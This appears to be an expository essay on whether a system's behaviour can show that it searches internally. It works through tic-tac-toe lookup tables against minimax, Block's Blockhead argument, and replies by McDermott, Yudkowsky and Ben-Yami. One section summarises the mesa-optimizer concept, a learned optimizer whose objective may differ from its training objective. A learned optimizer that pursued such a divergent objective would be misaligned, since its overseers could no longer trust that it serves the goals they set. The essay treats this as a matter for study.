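# Lookup Tables, Blockhead and the Inference from Behavior to Internal Search

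## The inference from behavior to internal search

A computer program that answers hard questions well may work out each answer when asked, or it may retrieve an answer that a person or a training process fixed beforehand. Someone who sees only the questions and answers may not be able to tell which. The problem arises in the philosophy of mind, where it bears on what counts as intelligence, and in the study of neural networks, where people sometimes conclude that a system must be searching for its answers because it performs so well.

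The *input-output behavior* of a system is the mapping from every input it could receive to the output it would return. Any actual test samples only a small part of this mapping. The *mechanism* is whatever happens inside the system to produce the outputs. One possible mechanism is a *lookup table*, which stores a separate answer for each possible input and returns it on a match. Another is *internal search*, in which the system, while running, generates candidate answers or plans, evaluates them against a criterion and selects among them based on the results.

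The two mechanisms also differ in when the hard work happens. A lookup table may take enormous effort to fill, but all of that effort happens during *construction time*, the period when people build or train the system. Internal search, as defined here, happens at *run time*, the period when the system answers an input.

### Two programs for tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to write out both mechanisms in full. A table needs a row for every board on which someone has to move, so the first step is to count boards. Dubberly, in a visual map of the game, starts with the nine squares open to the first player, the eight open to the second and so on, which gives 986,410 boards when every order of moves counts separately. Merging boards that differ only in the order of moves leaves 6,046. Removing boards where play continued after a win leaves 5,478, and treating rotations and mirror images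 as one board would reduce the total to 765.

The figure of 5,478 is easy to check by hand. If X moves first, the boards to remove from the 6,046 are those on which one player moved after the other had three in a row. With six marks down there are 8 × 20 = 160 of these (eight possible lines for X, twenty ways to place three Os in the other six squares). With seven marks there are 8 × 15 = 120, with eight marks 8 × 6 × 5 = 240, and with nine marks 8 × 6 = 48. That makes 568, and 6,046 − 568 = 5,478. The total includes finished games, as does the count in Mueller's teaching code, which merges duplicate boards and stops at the end of each game. A finished game needs no reply, so the table needs somewhat fewer than 5,478 rows.

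The second program stores no moves at all. It runs *minimax*, a procedure that works backward from the ends of games. A finished game gets the value +1 if X has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if O has won. A board with X to move gets the largest value among the boards that X can reach in one move, and a board with O to move gets the smallest. Take this board, with X to move:

```
X | O | .
. | O | X
O | X | .
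```

Three squares are open, so X has three possible moves and O has two replies to each. After O's reply one square remains, and the program plays it if the game is not over.

| X's candidate move | Results of O's two replies | Value (the smaller result) |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | Middle left: X wins (+1). Bottom right: draw (0) | 0 |
| Middle left | Top right: O wins (−1). Bottom right: draw (0) | −1 |
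| Bottom right | Top right: O wins (−1). Middle left: X wins (+1) | −1 |

The largest of the three values is 0, so the program plays top right, which blocks O's diagonal. The procedure is the same on an empty board but has many more branches.

Suppose a programmer runs minimax once on every unfinished board, records each chosen move in a lookup table and deletes the minimax code. If the original program always breaks ties in the same way (say, by taking the first of the equally good squares in reading order), the table and the program give the same move on every board, so no series of games could tell them apart. Yet the program examines possible futures at each turn, while the table only matches the board to a stored row. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that raises the same contrast for conversation, because it replies by retrieving stored conversations.

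Shannon (1950) described the same two methods for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. A machine could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backward, or it could look up the correct move in a "dictionary" with an entry for every position. He judged both impractical. With about 30 legal moves per turn, one move by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities, so a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ variations. At one variation per microsecond, choosing the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. The dictionary would need roughly 10⁴³ entries.

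Shannon's practical proposal was to look only a few moves ahead and then score the position roughly, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with adjustments for factors such as mobility and weak pawns. This is still internal search, because the criterion can be a crude estimate and the search can stop well before the end of the game. A system can therefore search and still play badly, and a perfect lookup table, if anyone could build one, would beat it.

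### Two meanings of "search"

Computer scientists use "search" both for finding an item in a store and for exploring possible solutions, and the two senses are easily confused. A lookup table may well search in the first sense. If its rows are stored in a long list, the program has to scan the list until it reaches the row for the present board. But the scan only compares the present input with stored inputs and doesn't evaluate the moves. If the matching row contained a losing move, the scan would run the same way and the program would output that move.

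Search in the second sense compares possible answers and tests whether they solve the problem. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described the task of a problem-solving system with limited resources as generating possible solutions one after another until one passes the test that defines the problem. They located intelligence in the order of generation, since a system that produces promising candidates early wastes less effort. This doesn't apply to a lookup table, because a clever index can speed up the scan but can't improve the moves.

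"Internal search" always has the second sense here. A *search problem*, by contrast, is a task of finding an object that meets a condition, by any method. Finding a winning move is a search problem for both the lookup table and the minimax program, but only the minimax program solves it by internal search. People often argue loosely that because a task is a search problem, whatever solves it must search, without showing that no other method could solve it.

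### Structure and behavior in the definition of an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made a closely related distinction central to work on AI safety. It calls a system an *optimizer* if the system internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. This definition is a little narrower than internal search, because it requires an explicit objective as well as some criterion of selection. The paper's main concern is the *mesa-optimizer*, a learned model that is itself an optimizer, because its objective might differ from the one its designers used in training.

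Hubinger and colleagues add that whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure" and does not depend on its input-output behavior. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but does no optimizing itself. A person did the optimizing earlier, by searching possible designs for one that would hold water.

The two tic-tac-toe programs confirm the statement. The minimax program generates moves and chooses among them by a score written explicitly in its code, so it meets the definition. The table does not, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for every input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer. The two programs behave identically, so their behavior cannot show which one is the optimizer. The statement is true because of how optimizers are defined. Someone could define them by their results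 instead, but that definition could apply to anything, since, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, some objective can be assigned to the behavior of even a brick, if only the objective of doing exactly what it does.

Behavior can still be evidence of internal search, even though it cannot prove it alone. An argument can combine behavior with facts about the system's size, its training or the task. The same paper offers an argument like this. It notes that simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce an optimizer for that game. In chess, Go and shogi, however, the best programs of the time used explicit tree search. According to the paper, an ordinary network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally, at least under reasonable limits on computation.

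Hubinger and colleagues argue that training must divide the effort of finding good actions among all the situations a system might meet, while a system that searches at run time can devote all its effort to the situation it faces. The more the situations vary, the less effort training can give each one, and the greater the advantage of search. They present this as a toy model with questionable simplifications and support it with theoretical considerations rather than experiments. The argument is a reason to expect search in some systems, but it does not show that any particular network searches.

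### Why predictors raised the question

It seems more natural to ask whether a chess program searches than to ask the same of a *predictor*, a system trained to output what comes next in a sequence. Language models are the most familiar predictors. A common view held that a model trained to continue human writing could become at best as capable as the humans who wrote it. On that view, internal search would explain little, since the model would only be reproducing what people had already worked out.

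Yudkowsky (2023) attacked this view in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. (GPTs are a family of language models from OpenAI.) His main argument is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The person who wrote the list could pick the primes first and then multiply them, which is easy (89 × 97 = 8,633). A predictor that reads from left to right reaches 8,633 first and has to output 89 next, so it has to factor the number. When the primes have many digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a feasible time, though multiplying them is still fast.

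The same asymmetry appears where a page gives the output of a cryptographic hash function (a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse) followed by the text that produced it. It also appears in ordinary text. The author of a scientific paper only had to observe the results that the paper reports, whereas a predictor would have to anticipate them. A news story reports events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. Some passages took their authors hours or days to polish, but a model has to predict each next word in a fixed number of steps. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a person will make could take detailed knowledge of how they think.

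Yudkowsky concludes that the task has no ceiling at human level. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that training on human text must, as a matter of logic, cap a model at human ability. But we can infer little from a task's difficulty about how well any given system will do it. Yudkowsky himself expects GPT to fail on the primes once they are of any significant size. In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one reader objected that nobody had given a reason to think real architectures, with realistic limits on size and training data, could ever predict that well. Another made the related point that we can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what its training objective would reward in principle. Neither objection refutes the argument about the ceiling, but both bear on whether any system gets far above human level in practice, and by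 what means.

The post gives examples that make it tempting to think language models run an internal search, though it does not claim that they do. For example, a table of all products of large primes would be hopelessly long, and one obvious way to factor a number is to try candidate divisors until one works. Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested a similar possibility on different grounds: since humans often act as optimizers, predicting what a human will do might require running a process similar to human judgment, and a system with the machinery for that could reuse it to do its own optimization.

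### The inference in four steps

Together, these considerations suggest an argument from what a system achieves to how it works. The steps below include, for each premise, the kind of finding that would refute it.

1. The system predicts or solves beyond human level across a wide domain. *Fair tests on new problems from that domain, with skilled people doing as well or better, would refute this.*
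2. The answers are too many to have been stored. *A store of feasible size that covers all the inputs would refute this.*
3. Whatever is not stored must be found by search. *One method that gets right answers with neither a stored list nor a search would refute this*, and the known rule for the game of Nim, which tells a won position from a lost one by simple arithmetic on the piles, is a candidate.
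4. So the system searches internally.

The third premise has to be about search at run time. A search during construction, like the one that filled the tic-tac-toe table, would also explain where the good answers came from, but it would not support the conclusion.

The first premise, that the system's answers are beyond human level, rules out the explanation that its builders copied them from people. Copying would be enough to explain the quality of answers that were no better than people's. The premise does not by itself rule out a lookup table, since a machine could have computed the entries.

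Even if every premise is granted, the argument shows only that the system searches on some inputs. The fact that a system cannot store *all* of its answers implies at most that it finds *some* of them another way. A chess program, for example, might take its first ten moves from a stored book of openings and search only after that. The argument therefore leaves open whether the system searched on the input that impressed an observer.

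## Block's machine and what it proves

The four-step argument needs its second premise, about storage, because good answers alone do not show how a system found them. In the best-known case for this, Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could talk sensibly about anything for an hour and yet, he argued, would have no intelligence at all. He used it to defend *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it. According to psychologism, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently.

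Block uses "intelligent" to mean possessing thought or reason, not to compare one person's intelligence with another's. He also does not require intelligent beings to have psychological mechanisms like ours. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make movies we enjoy, but whose mechanisms turn out to be very different. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence.

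### A behavioral definition of intelligence

Block argued against a definition that grew out of the Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with whether they could do well in an imitation game. In Block's version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, each in a separate room, for a fixed period such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

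Defining intelligence as passing this test makes the test infallible. It then makes no sense to ask whether a machine passed by luck, or whether an intelligent one failed for some irrelevant reason. A natural repair is to define intelligence as a *disposition* to pass, so that a single result is only evidence. But this definition still depends on the judge, who might reject an intelligent machine because its style is machinelike, or accept an unintelligent one. People accepted an unintelligent program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words and answered the highest-ranked one, so "My father is afraid of everybody" drew one of its stock replies about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

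Block therefore removes the judge. In his 1981 paper, he supposes for the sake of argument that someone could define a "sensible" reply in terms acceptable to *behaviorism*, the view that mental states consist in what people do or would do. He then tries to refute behaviorism even with that definition granted. In a later chapter, which edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines* course distributes, he objects that "sensible" is already a mental notion, so a definition that relies on it explains one mental notion by another.

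His last repair replaces the disposition with a *capacity*, because an intelligent person who has decided to play dumb could answer sensibly but is not disposed to. Block calls the resulting definition the neo-Turing Test conception. It defines intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. This includes questions that no judge ever asks, so the definition concerns a system's complete input-output behavior in conversation, not just a sample.

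Block accepts three older objections to behaviorism as decisive for states like pain and desire, but they do not defeat this definition. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what people do depends on all their mental states together. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one on offer only if they know what it is and don't mind owing a favor, so no single disposition corresponds to the desire. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors, some of whom feel pain but have no tendency to show it, while others show every sign of pain but feel none. Other philosophers pointed out that paralyzed people and brains in vats could be in pain without any of the usual dispositions.

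In most of these examples, someone has the mental state without the behavior, and the move from dispositions to capacities deals with the corresponding cases for intelligence. Examples of the behavior without the mental state are a more serious threat. An actor can fake pain, but it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly, in reply to every possible question, without being intelligent. The older objections therefore leave open whether the right capacity is enough for intelligence, and Block designed his machine to show that it is not.

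### How the machine works

The construction starts with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less. Most of these strings are nonsense. Programmers pick out the *sensible strings*, which read as conversations in which at least the second speaker always replies sensibly. Block expects the programmers would need to imitate a definite personality, and suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions. The programmers record all the sensible strings on tape for the machine to use.

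1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random and prints its fourth sentence. It continues in the same way until the hour is over.

Suppose the tape held only these four strings:

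| String | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do you play chess? | Badly. | Who taught you? | My brother, who cheated. |
| 2 | Do you play chess? | Badly. | Do you enjoy it? | Only when I win. |
| 3 | Do you play chess? | No, just cards. | Who taught you? | My grandmother. |
| 4 | Do you play chess? | No, just cards. | Do you enjoy it? | Yes, if we play for money. |

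If the judge opens with "Do you play chess?", all four strings match. Say the machine picks string 2 and prints "Badly." The judge then asks "Who taught you?" String 2 no longer matches but string 1 does, so the machine prints "My brother, who cheated." If it had started with string 3 or 4, it would have printed "My grandmother" in reply to the same question. The replies fit together because the machine matches the whole conversation so far, not just the latest sentence. With only four strings, it would have nothing to print after any other question, but the full tape has a continuation for everything the judge could type.

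In the tree-searching variant, the programmers write one sensible reply to each sentence the judge could open with. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, write one reply to each of those, and continue until the conversation fills the hour. In the example, they might keep "Badly." and drop the strings about cards. Strings 1 and 2 would then share a single path until the judge's second question, where the tree branches. This avoids a lot of duplication, and the machine only has to follow the branch that matches the judge's words.

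McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that because the tree fixes every reply, the judge's sentences alone are enough to identify the right entry. The tree is therefore a lookup table in the strict sense, with one stored answer for each possible sequence of sentences from the judge. McDermott also notices that the machine's replies need humanlike timing. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so printing both answers at the same speed would reveal the machine. His solution is to store a time in milliseconds with each character of the reply.

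In Block's names "string-searcher" and "tree-searcher", "search" means finding an item in a store. Although the string-searcher isolates several continuations before selecting one, this is not internal search, because it selects at random and never assesses whether one continuation is better than another.

The basic idea is older than Block's paper. Shieber (2006) points out in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched it in 1956, six years after Shannon had described a dictionary of moves for chess. They observed that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but would not fit our usual idea of it. They also wanted a definition of thinking to take account of how a machine arrives at its responses, which is close to psychologism. Block developed the argument in full and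 defended it against many objections. The nickname "Blockhead" came later. Block, commenting in an online forum as NedBlock (2010), credited it to a textbook by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson.

### The argument and its first three premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour.
2. Programmers could, in principle, list the sensible ones.
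3. A machine that retrieves its replies from the list has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever the judge types.
4. This machine is not intelligent.
5. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

The first premise holds for typed conversation. If a keyboard has *k* keys and nobody can press more than *n* of them in an hour, there are at most (*k* + 1)ⁿ sequences that someone could type in that hour, counting "no key" as an extra option at each step. If the judge's pauses matter, the machine can round them to the nearest millisecond.

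Block argues that the same holds for everything a person sees, hears or feels. Suppose a converter covered the sense organs and rounded every signal, so that a stimulus of 0.111… units became 0.11. He claims that fine enough rounding (or *quantization*) would change neither thought nor behavior, and that only finitely many sequences of stimuli could then occur in a finite time. Because he prefers not to rest his case on physiology, he adds a conceptual argument. Martian eyes might work like movie cameras that send the brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures. If the Martians were otherwise like us, nobody should call them unintelligent because of their eyes. With *m* dots there are 2ᵐ possible pictures, so there are only finitely many series of any given length. Block's argument needs only the premise that an intelligent being *could* have finitely many possible inputs.

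Programmers could then catalog sequences of stimuli as they cataloged sentences, and build a robot that only retrieves stored responses yet acts as intelligently as a person in every possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes this extended Blockhead as a creature that looks human and has a programmed response for every input it can discriminate at each stage of its life.

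The second premise can hold even if the programmers can't anticipate everything a clever judge might think of, as NedBlock explained in his forum comments. The programmers go through every sequence of letters and spaces that the judge could type in the time remaining. One of these sequences describes a laser, and another describes a similar device that would violate the laws of physics. Nobody has to think of either device beforehand, because the enumeration includes both descriptions. The programmers only have to reply to each sequence as an intelligent person would.

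The list would be absurdly long, but Block answers that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, since it attacks a claim about the concept of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this relies on a disputed link between what we can conceive and what is possible. The dispute seems to matter little here, because people can make a complete table for tic-tac-toe, and it is hard to see how making a finite table longer would create a contradiction.

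The third premise is that the machine itself has the capacity. A two-way radio gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end, but the capacity belongs to that person, who must hear each question to answer it. The programmers of Block's machine never see what the judge types. Another objection is that a machine with old tapes could not discuss the latest news. Block replies that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, and that the programmers could choose to imitate someone like him.

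The fixed time limit looks like a more serious problem. The programmers have to know how long the test will last, and the machine would have nothing to print if the judge kept going past the hour. A larger tree could handle any given longer test, but no finite tree of this kind could handle tests of every length. Block replies that people have limits too. Few could pass a Turing test that lasted ninety years and none could pass one that lasted five hundred, so intelligence cannot require an unlimited capacity.

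A critic might say that people stop talking only because of boredom, madness or death, and that they could otherwise go on indefinitely. Noam Chomsky similarly claims that our mechanisms for understanding language can handle sentences of any length. Block accepts that people probably differ from his machine in this way. But describing the difference requires distinguishing the mechanisms of language from those of memory, motivation and emotion. That requires a theory of what happens inside, which the behaviorist wanted to do without.

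He also doubts that ignoring death would be enough. If people cannot erase long-term memories, a person who never died would eventually run out of room for new ones and stop being able to converse normally. If human memory holds, say, two hundred years of conversation, a machine whose strings looped back to their beginnings after a thousand years might keep up with a person forever.

These replies work against the behaviorist, but the difference Block concedes is important. Minimax can play on a larger board without any new principle, whereas a table built for one board size is useless on another. McDermott adds that the judges must not compare their conversations, because a tree gives exactly the same reply to every judge who opens with the same sentence, and they would eventually notice.

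Even if all its premises are true, the argument does not quite establish psychologism, which concerns two systems with identical behavior. Block admits this and suggests that the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to record exactly what she would say in each case. She and the machine would then respond alike, but on Block's view only she would be thinking.

### The intuition behind the fourth premise

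Block says that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster." He uses a story about chess to answer the charge that he has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, waits for the reply, copies that onto the first board, and so on. Once we know his method, we stop treating the games as evidence that Jones is a genius. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story is true.) So our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that mislead because they only echo someone else's intelligence.

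The story shows that performance can mislead, but it is not a close parallel to Block's machine. Jones depends on grandmasters who respond to each position as it arises, so he is more like the two-way radio. Block also says, in footnote 16, that being an echo is not what makes the machine unintelligent. If the same machine, tapes included, came into existence by a cosmic accident, its replies would not echo anyone, but Block thinks it would be just as unintelligent because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort." He bases his verdict on how the machine works, and his remark that it exhibits only the intelligence of its programmers explains how its replies came to be good.

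The premise is therefore a judgment that simple matching, however large the store, is not thought. Block says that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He suggests that this richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he would like to be able to say more. He argues by analogy that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

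This is a fair defense as long as people agree about the example, as they do about paper clips, but they don't entirely agree about Block's machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Blockhead at least processes information, which, together with its behavior, might justify crediting it with some intelligence. McDermott thinks people are misled because they look at the small program that does the matching instead of the whole table, which might be an optimized version of an intelligent program. Neither argument proves that the machine would be intelligent, but people can reject the intuition that it wouldn't be, and Block has no theory of intelligence to rely on instead.

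### Ben-Yami's objection

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but argues that this is because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviorism. He takes from Wittgenstein the idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be "chaos inside." He compares the machine to a man who courts someone by reciting romantic poetry that another man whispers to him.

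Whether the objection works depends on what counts as linguistic behavior. If it means only which sentences are given in reply to which, the objection fails. The programmers can give the machine exactly Aunt Bertha's replies, so nothing in the replies could disqualify it without disqualifying her too. If linguistic behavior includes the difference between composing a reply and reciting one, then she and the machine do behave differently. But that difference would not appear in any transcript. Someone could detect it only by finding out how each of them came to produce the words, which is very close to what Block was arguing for.

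The machine that arose by accident is another problem for the comparison, since nobody is whispering to it. A behaviorist would have to say what is wrong with its linguistic behavior without mentioning how it produces its sentences. One possible answer is that a machine that only types never acts on what it says. It can print "I'll open the window", but it can't open one. This is a difference in behavior and a reasonable objection to the teletype version, but not to Block's robot, which would open the window.

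So the objection is strongest as a proposal to use "behavior" in a broader sense. Block's point holds for input-output behavior, which is what someone relies on when inferring a mechanism from a record of questions and answers.

### From intelligence to internal search

We can assess the inference from behavior to internal search without deciding whether the machine is intelligent. If we replace "is intelligent" with "searches internally", the first three premises stay the same and the fourth becomes a claim about how the machine is built. That claim follows from Block's description, in which the machine only matches and retrieves, so it doesn't depend on intuitions about minds. Even if McDermott is right that the table would be intelligent, it still wouldn't search at run time.

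The argument generalizes to any system that can receive only finitely many inputs and gives a definite output for each. A lookup table can store every input with its output. The table then has the same input-output behavior as the original system but does not search, even if the original did. (If the original is partly random, the table can store the probability of each output and draw at random.) So no input-output behavior over a finite set of inputs entails internal search. The two tic-tac-toe programs are an example anyone can build. Block's machine applies the same construction to conversation, where it is much less obvious that a table could match the behavior.

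Taking longer over harder questions does not prove that a system is working out its answers either. McDermott's table stores a delay with each reply, so it would slow down on the same questions.

The result is only about what behavior entails, so behavior can still count as evidence. The result does not show that any real system is a lookup table, or that anyone could build one for conversation. In his 2010 comments, Ned Block called the machine impossible and said this was fine because his point was conceptual.

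Other mechanisms are harder to classify than the table, in which nothing that happens at run time corresponds to comparing alternatives. Block also imagines a computer that starts from the position and velocity of every particle in someone's body, calculates how they will all move, and controls a robot accordingly. It stores no replies. He thinks it arguably isn't intelligent, because it only computes trajectories to mimic a person's thinking. If the simulated person would compare several chess moves before choosing one, something in the calculation corresponds to that comparison, although the program has no step for generating or scoring moves. One could reasonably count this as internal search or refuse to.

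The four-step argument excludes a table by its size, which is a fact about the system's internals rather than its input-output behavior. Block similarly argues that critics who would save the behavioral definition of intelligence by requiring the machine to avoid exponential growth have already added a condition on how it works.

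## Where the stored answers come from

A lookup table returns good answers only if something put them there. Block remarked that his machine exhibits only the intelligence of its programmers, which suggests that a table only moves the work of solving problems from run time to construction time.

Block considers the objection that the same could be said of any machine people design. If his machine prints a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation, so a colleague could praise that person for it. Block thinks an intelligent machine would be different, because its designers would presumably give it general methods for learning and solving problems, and its puns would then be its own. McDermott makes a similar point about games. A program can find a forced win that its programmer never thought of because it lies too many moves ahead.

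The tic-tac-toe table falls between Block's two cases. No person chose the move in each row, so no one like Jones deserves credit for the moves, but a minimax search computed all of them before the first game.

### Tracing a table to its source

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay about consciousness, Yudkowsky (2008) asked where the contents of a giant lookup table (a "GLUT") could have come from. A body with such a table in place of its brain looks like what philosophers call a "zombie", an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but isn't conscious. Yudkowsky replied with a rule he calls "Follow-The-Improbability". Hardly any of the possible tables of that size would produce humanlike behavior, so something must explain why this one does.

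The obvious explanation for the table's answers is that someone took a complete description of a human brain and computed its response to every possible input. Yudkowsky compares such a table to a cellphone, which can talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person on the other end of the line. If someone instead generated huge numbers of random tables and picked one that behaved like a person, whatever did the picking explains the answers. If a philosopher insists that the right table turned up by chance, Yudkowsky answers that the philosopher picked it by specifying it in the thought experiment. He thinks a table that really did arise by chance would not be conscious.

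He also wrote that he could not recall anyone claiming that such a table is conscious. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued that it is no less conscious than an ordinary program that passes the Turing test, according to *Re: Implementation*, an online message by hal (1999).

The tracing method works for good answers as well as for consciousness. The tic-tac-toe table needs 4,520 rows, because 958 of the 5,478 boards are finished games. On the board worked through earlier, only one of the three open squares avoids a loss against good play, so a random choice would be right one time in three. A table with thousands of correct rows was almost certainly not filled in by luck.

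But the stored answers need not come from a search. Yudkowsky's example of an ordinary precomputed table holds the 10,000 products of two whole numbers from 1 to 100. A programmer would fill it by multiplying, without comparing candidate answers. Tracing a table back therefore leads to the process that computed or selected its contents, but showing that this process was a search takes a further argument.

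### McDermott's ground rules

McDermott thinks people accept Block's argument too easily because they never ask how anyone could make the table. He proposes three ground rules for discussing it.

First, the table must be exhaustive. Suppose a judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A programmer could save a lot of space by storing the name in a variable and inserting it into later replies, instead of keeping a separate branch for every name. McDermott forbids this and all similar shortcuts. Block had suggested combining a small number of trees with a "bag of tricks", but McDermott replies that with enough tricks the result would be an ordinary AI program, which nobody could assume was trivial.

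The second rule is that the table must not come from people acting out every possible conversation, which is how Block described its construction. McDermott begins with a single actor who plays Aunt Bertha and answers the judge live, which would plainly be cheating. Next he imagines a crowd of actors, one for each sentence the judge could type. Each records a reply in advance, the judge's sentence determines which recording plays, and the crowd then prepares for every possible next sentence. Then the actors work two turns ahead, then three, until they have recorded every possible hour-long conversation before the test starts. McDermott says that at each of the earlier stages, the judge is really talking to the actors with a delay. He sees no length of delay at which this would stop being true, so he rules out the complete recording too.

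The last stage, however, differs from the earlier ones in a way that doesn't depend on the length of the delay. At every earlier stage, what the judge types affects what the actors do next, because they continue only the branch the judge has taken. At the last stage, the actors have already finished, so nothing the judge types can affect them. Block relied on the same difference to distinguish his machine from a two-way radio. It may not settle who should count as a legitimate entrant in a Turing test, but it marks the point where all the work of composing replies has moved to construction time.

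McDermott would allow a table that arose by accident, though he notes that this also allows some strange tables. One possible table would give a proof or a counterexample for every mathematical conjecture that anyone could type in the time allowed. It could exist without anyone having solved anything, but nobody would have any way to find it among the tables that print gibberish.

McDermott's third rule is that we must leave open the possibility that a computer model of a person could account for everything about the mind except perhaps phenomenal consciousness (what experience feels like). Much of cognitive science assumes such models are possible. He adds that anyone who rejects this assumption doesn't need Block's argument, because they already think no program could be intelligent.

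### From a program to a table

The third rule gives McDermott another way to make the table. He imagines a computer model of Aunt Bertha that can hold a conversation. He argues that a series of changes, none of which affects the model's behavior, would turn it into a lookup table.

One such change is *loop unrolling*, which compilers use to make programs faster. A program might repeat an action a given number of times, checking before each repetition whether any remain. A compiler can rewrite it to do the action three times in a row whenever at least three repetitions remain. The new program is longer and checks less often but does the same thing.

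McDermott's proof applies this idea to the whole conversation:

1. Write the model as a loop. On each turn it reads the judge's sentence, works out a reply from its stored knowledge, prints the reply and updates the knowledge. Add a running limit on the time left, so that the loop must end within the hour.
2. Unroll one turn. Just after the model reads the judge's sentence, add a separate branch for every sentence the judge could have typed.
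3. Inside each branch, the sentence and the stored knowledge are now both fixed. Carry out in advance everything the model would do with them, including drawing any random numbers. The code for working out a reply shrinks to an instruction to print one particular reply with its timing.
4. Unroll the next turn inside every branch in the same way, and continue until each branch runs out of time.
5. Rearrange the nested branches into one list of "if" statements, each of which checks the conversation so far and prints the reply for it.

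The result is equivalent to Block's table, and the stored knowledge is gone. The model may have started with an entry recording that Bertha's husband is called Herb, but by the end that fact is reflected only in the many branches where somebody asks for his name and the program prints "Herb".

McDermott then asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent. He finds no plausible answer and concludes that the table has whatever mental states the model had, including any knowledge of mathematics, though the table can last only an hour.

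McDermott also thinks that building the table this way satisfies his second rule, because the transformations are "perfectly mindless". This is doubtful, because finding the printed reply in step 3 requires all the computation the model would have done in that situation. If running the model produces mental states, as McDermott is willing to suppose, then building the table would seem to produce them in every possible conversation. Yudkowsky noticed the same problem with computing a table from a human brain, which he said would create vast numbers of people, some of them in extreme pain. The table would then be a recording of their replies, much like the actors' recording that McDermott ruled out.

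McDermott also argues that the possible conversations of any computer that runs for a limited time could be drawn as a tree like Block's, because the computer passes through a limited number of states. The tree would not show how the computer gets from one state to the next, and the computer could be running an intelligent program to do so. This is correct, and it also applies to search, since the minimax program and the lookup table share one tree of possible games.

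### Unrolling minimax

We can follow the same transformation in tic-tac-toe. Take again the board with three open squares, where X is to move and minimax chooses top right. Once the program has recognized this board, the remaining work shrinks as a programmer does more of it in advance:

| Version | Work left for run time |
|---|---|
| Original program | Find the open squares, try each move and each reply, play out the last square, score the results and choose |
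| Lines of play written out | Score the ends of six known lines of play and choose |
| Final boards scored | Take the smaller of +1 and 0 for top right, of −1 and 0 for middle left, and of −1 and +1 for bottom right, then choose the largest |
| O's replies evaluated | Choose the largest of 0, −1 and −1 |
| Choice made | Return "top right" |

The fourth version is the last to compare candidate moves at run time. It no longer looks ahead, but it still has scores for three moves and picks the best. If someone changed the score of middle left from −1 to +1, the program would play middle left. The fifth and final version has no scores to compare or change.

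The programmer can treat the other boards the same way, working backward from the ends of games. With nothing stored, minimax examines 549,945 boards before making the first move, if we count different orders of moves separately and stop when a game ends. Once the programmer has stored the values of all 4,438 unfinished boards with at least three marks, minimax examines 585. In between, the program retrieves an answer on some boards and searches on others.

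When only the empty board remains, the program compares nine stored values. They are all 0, because good play leads to a draw after any first move, so the program takes the first square in reading order, top left. The programmer then adds the last row, which gives "top left" for the empty board. The program now makes no comparisons on any board, so the programmer can delete the scores.

### Why run-time search does not survive

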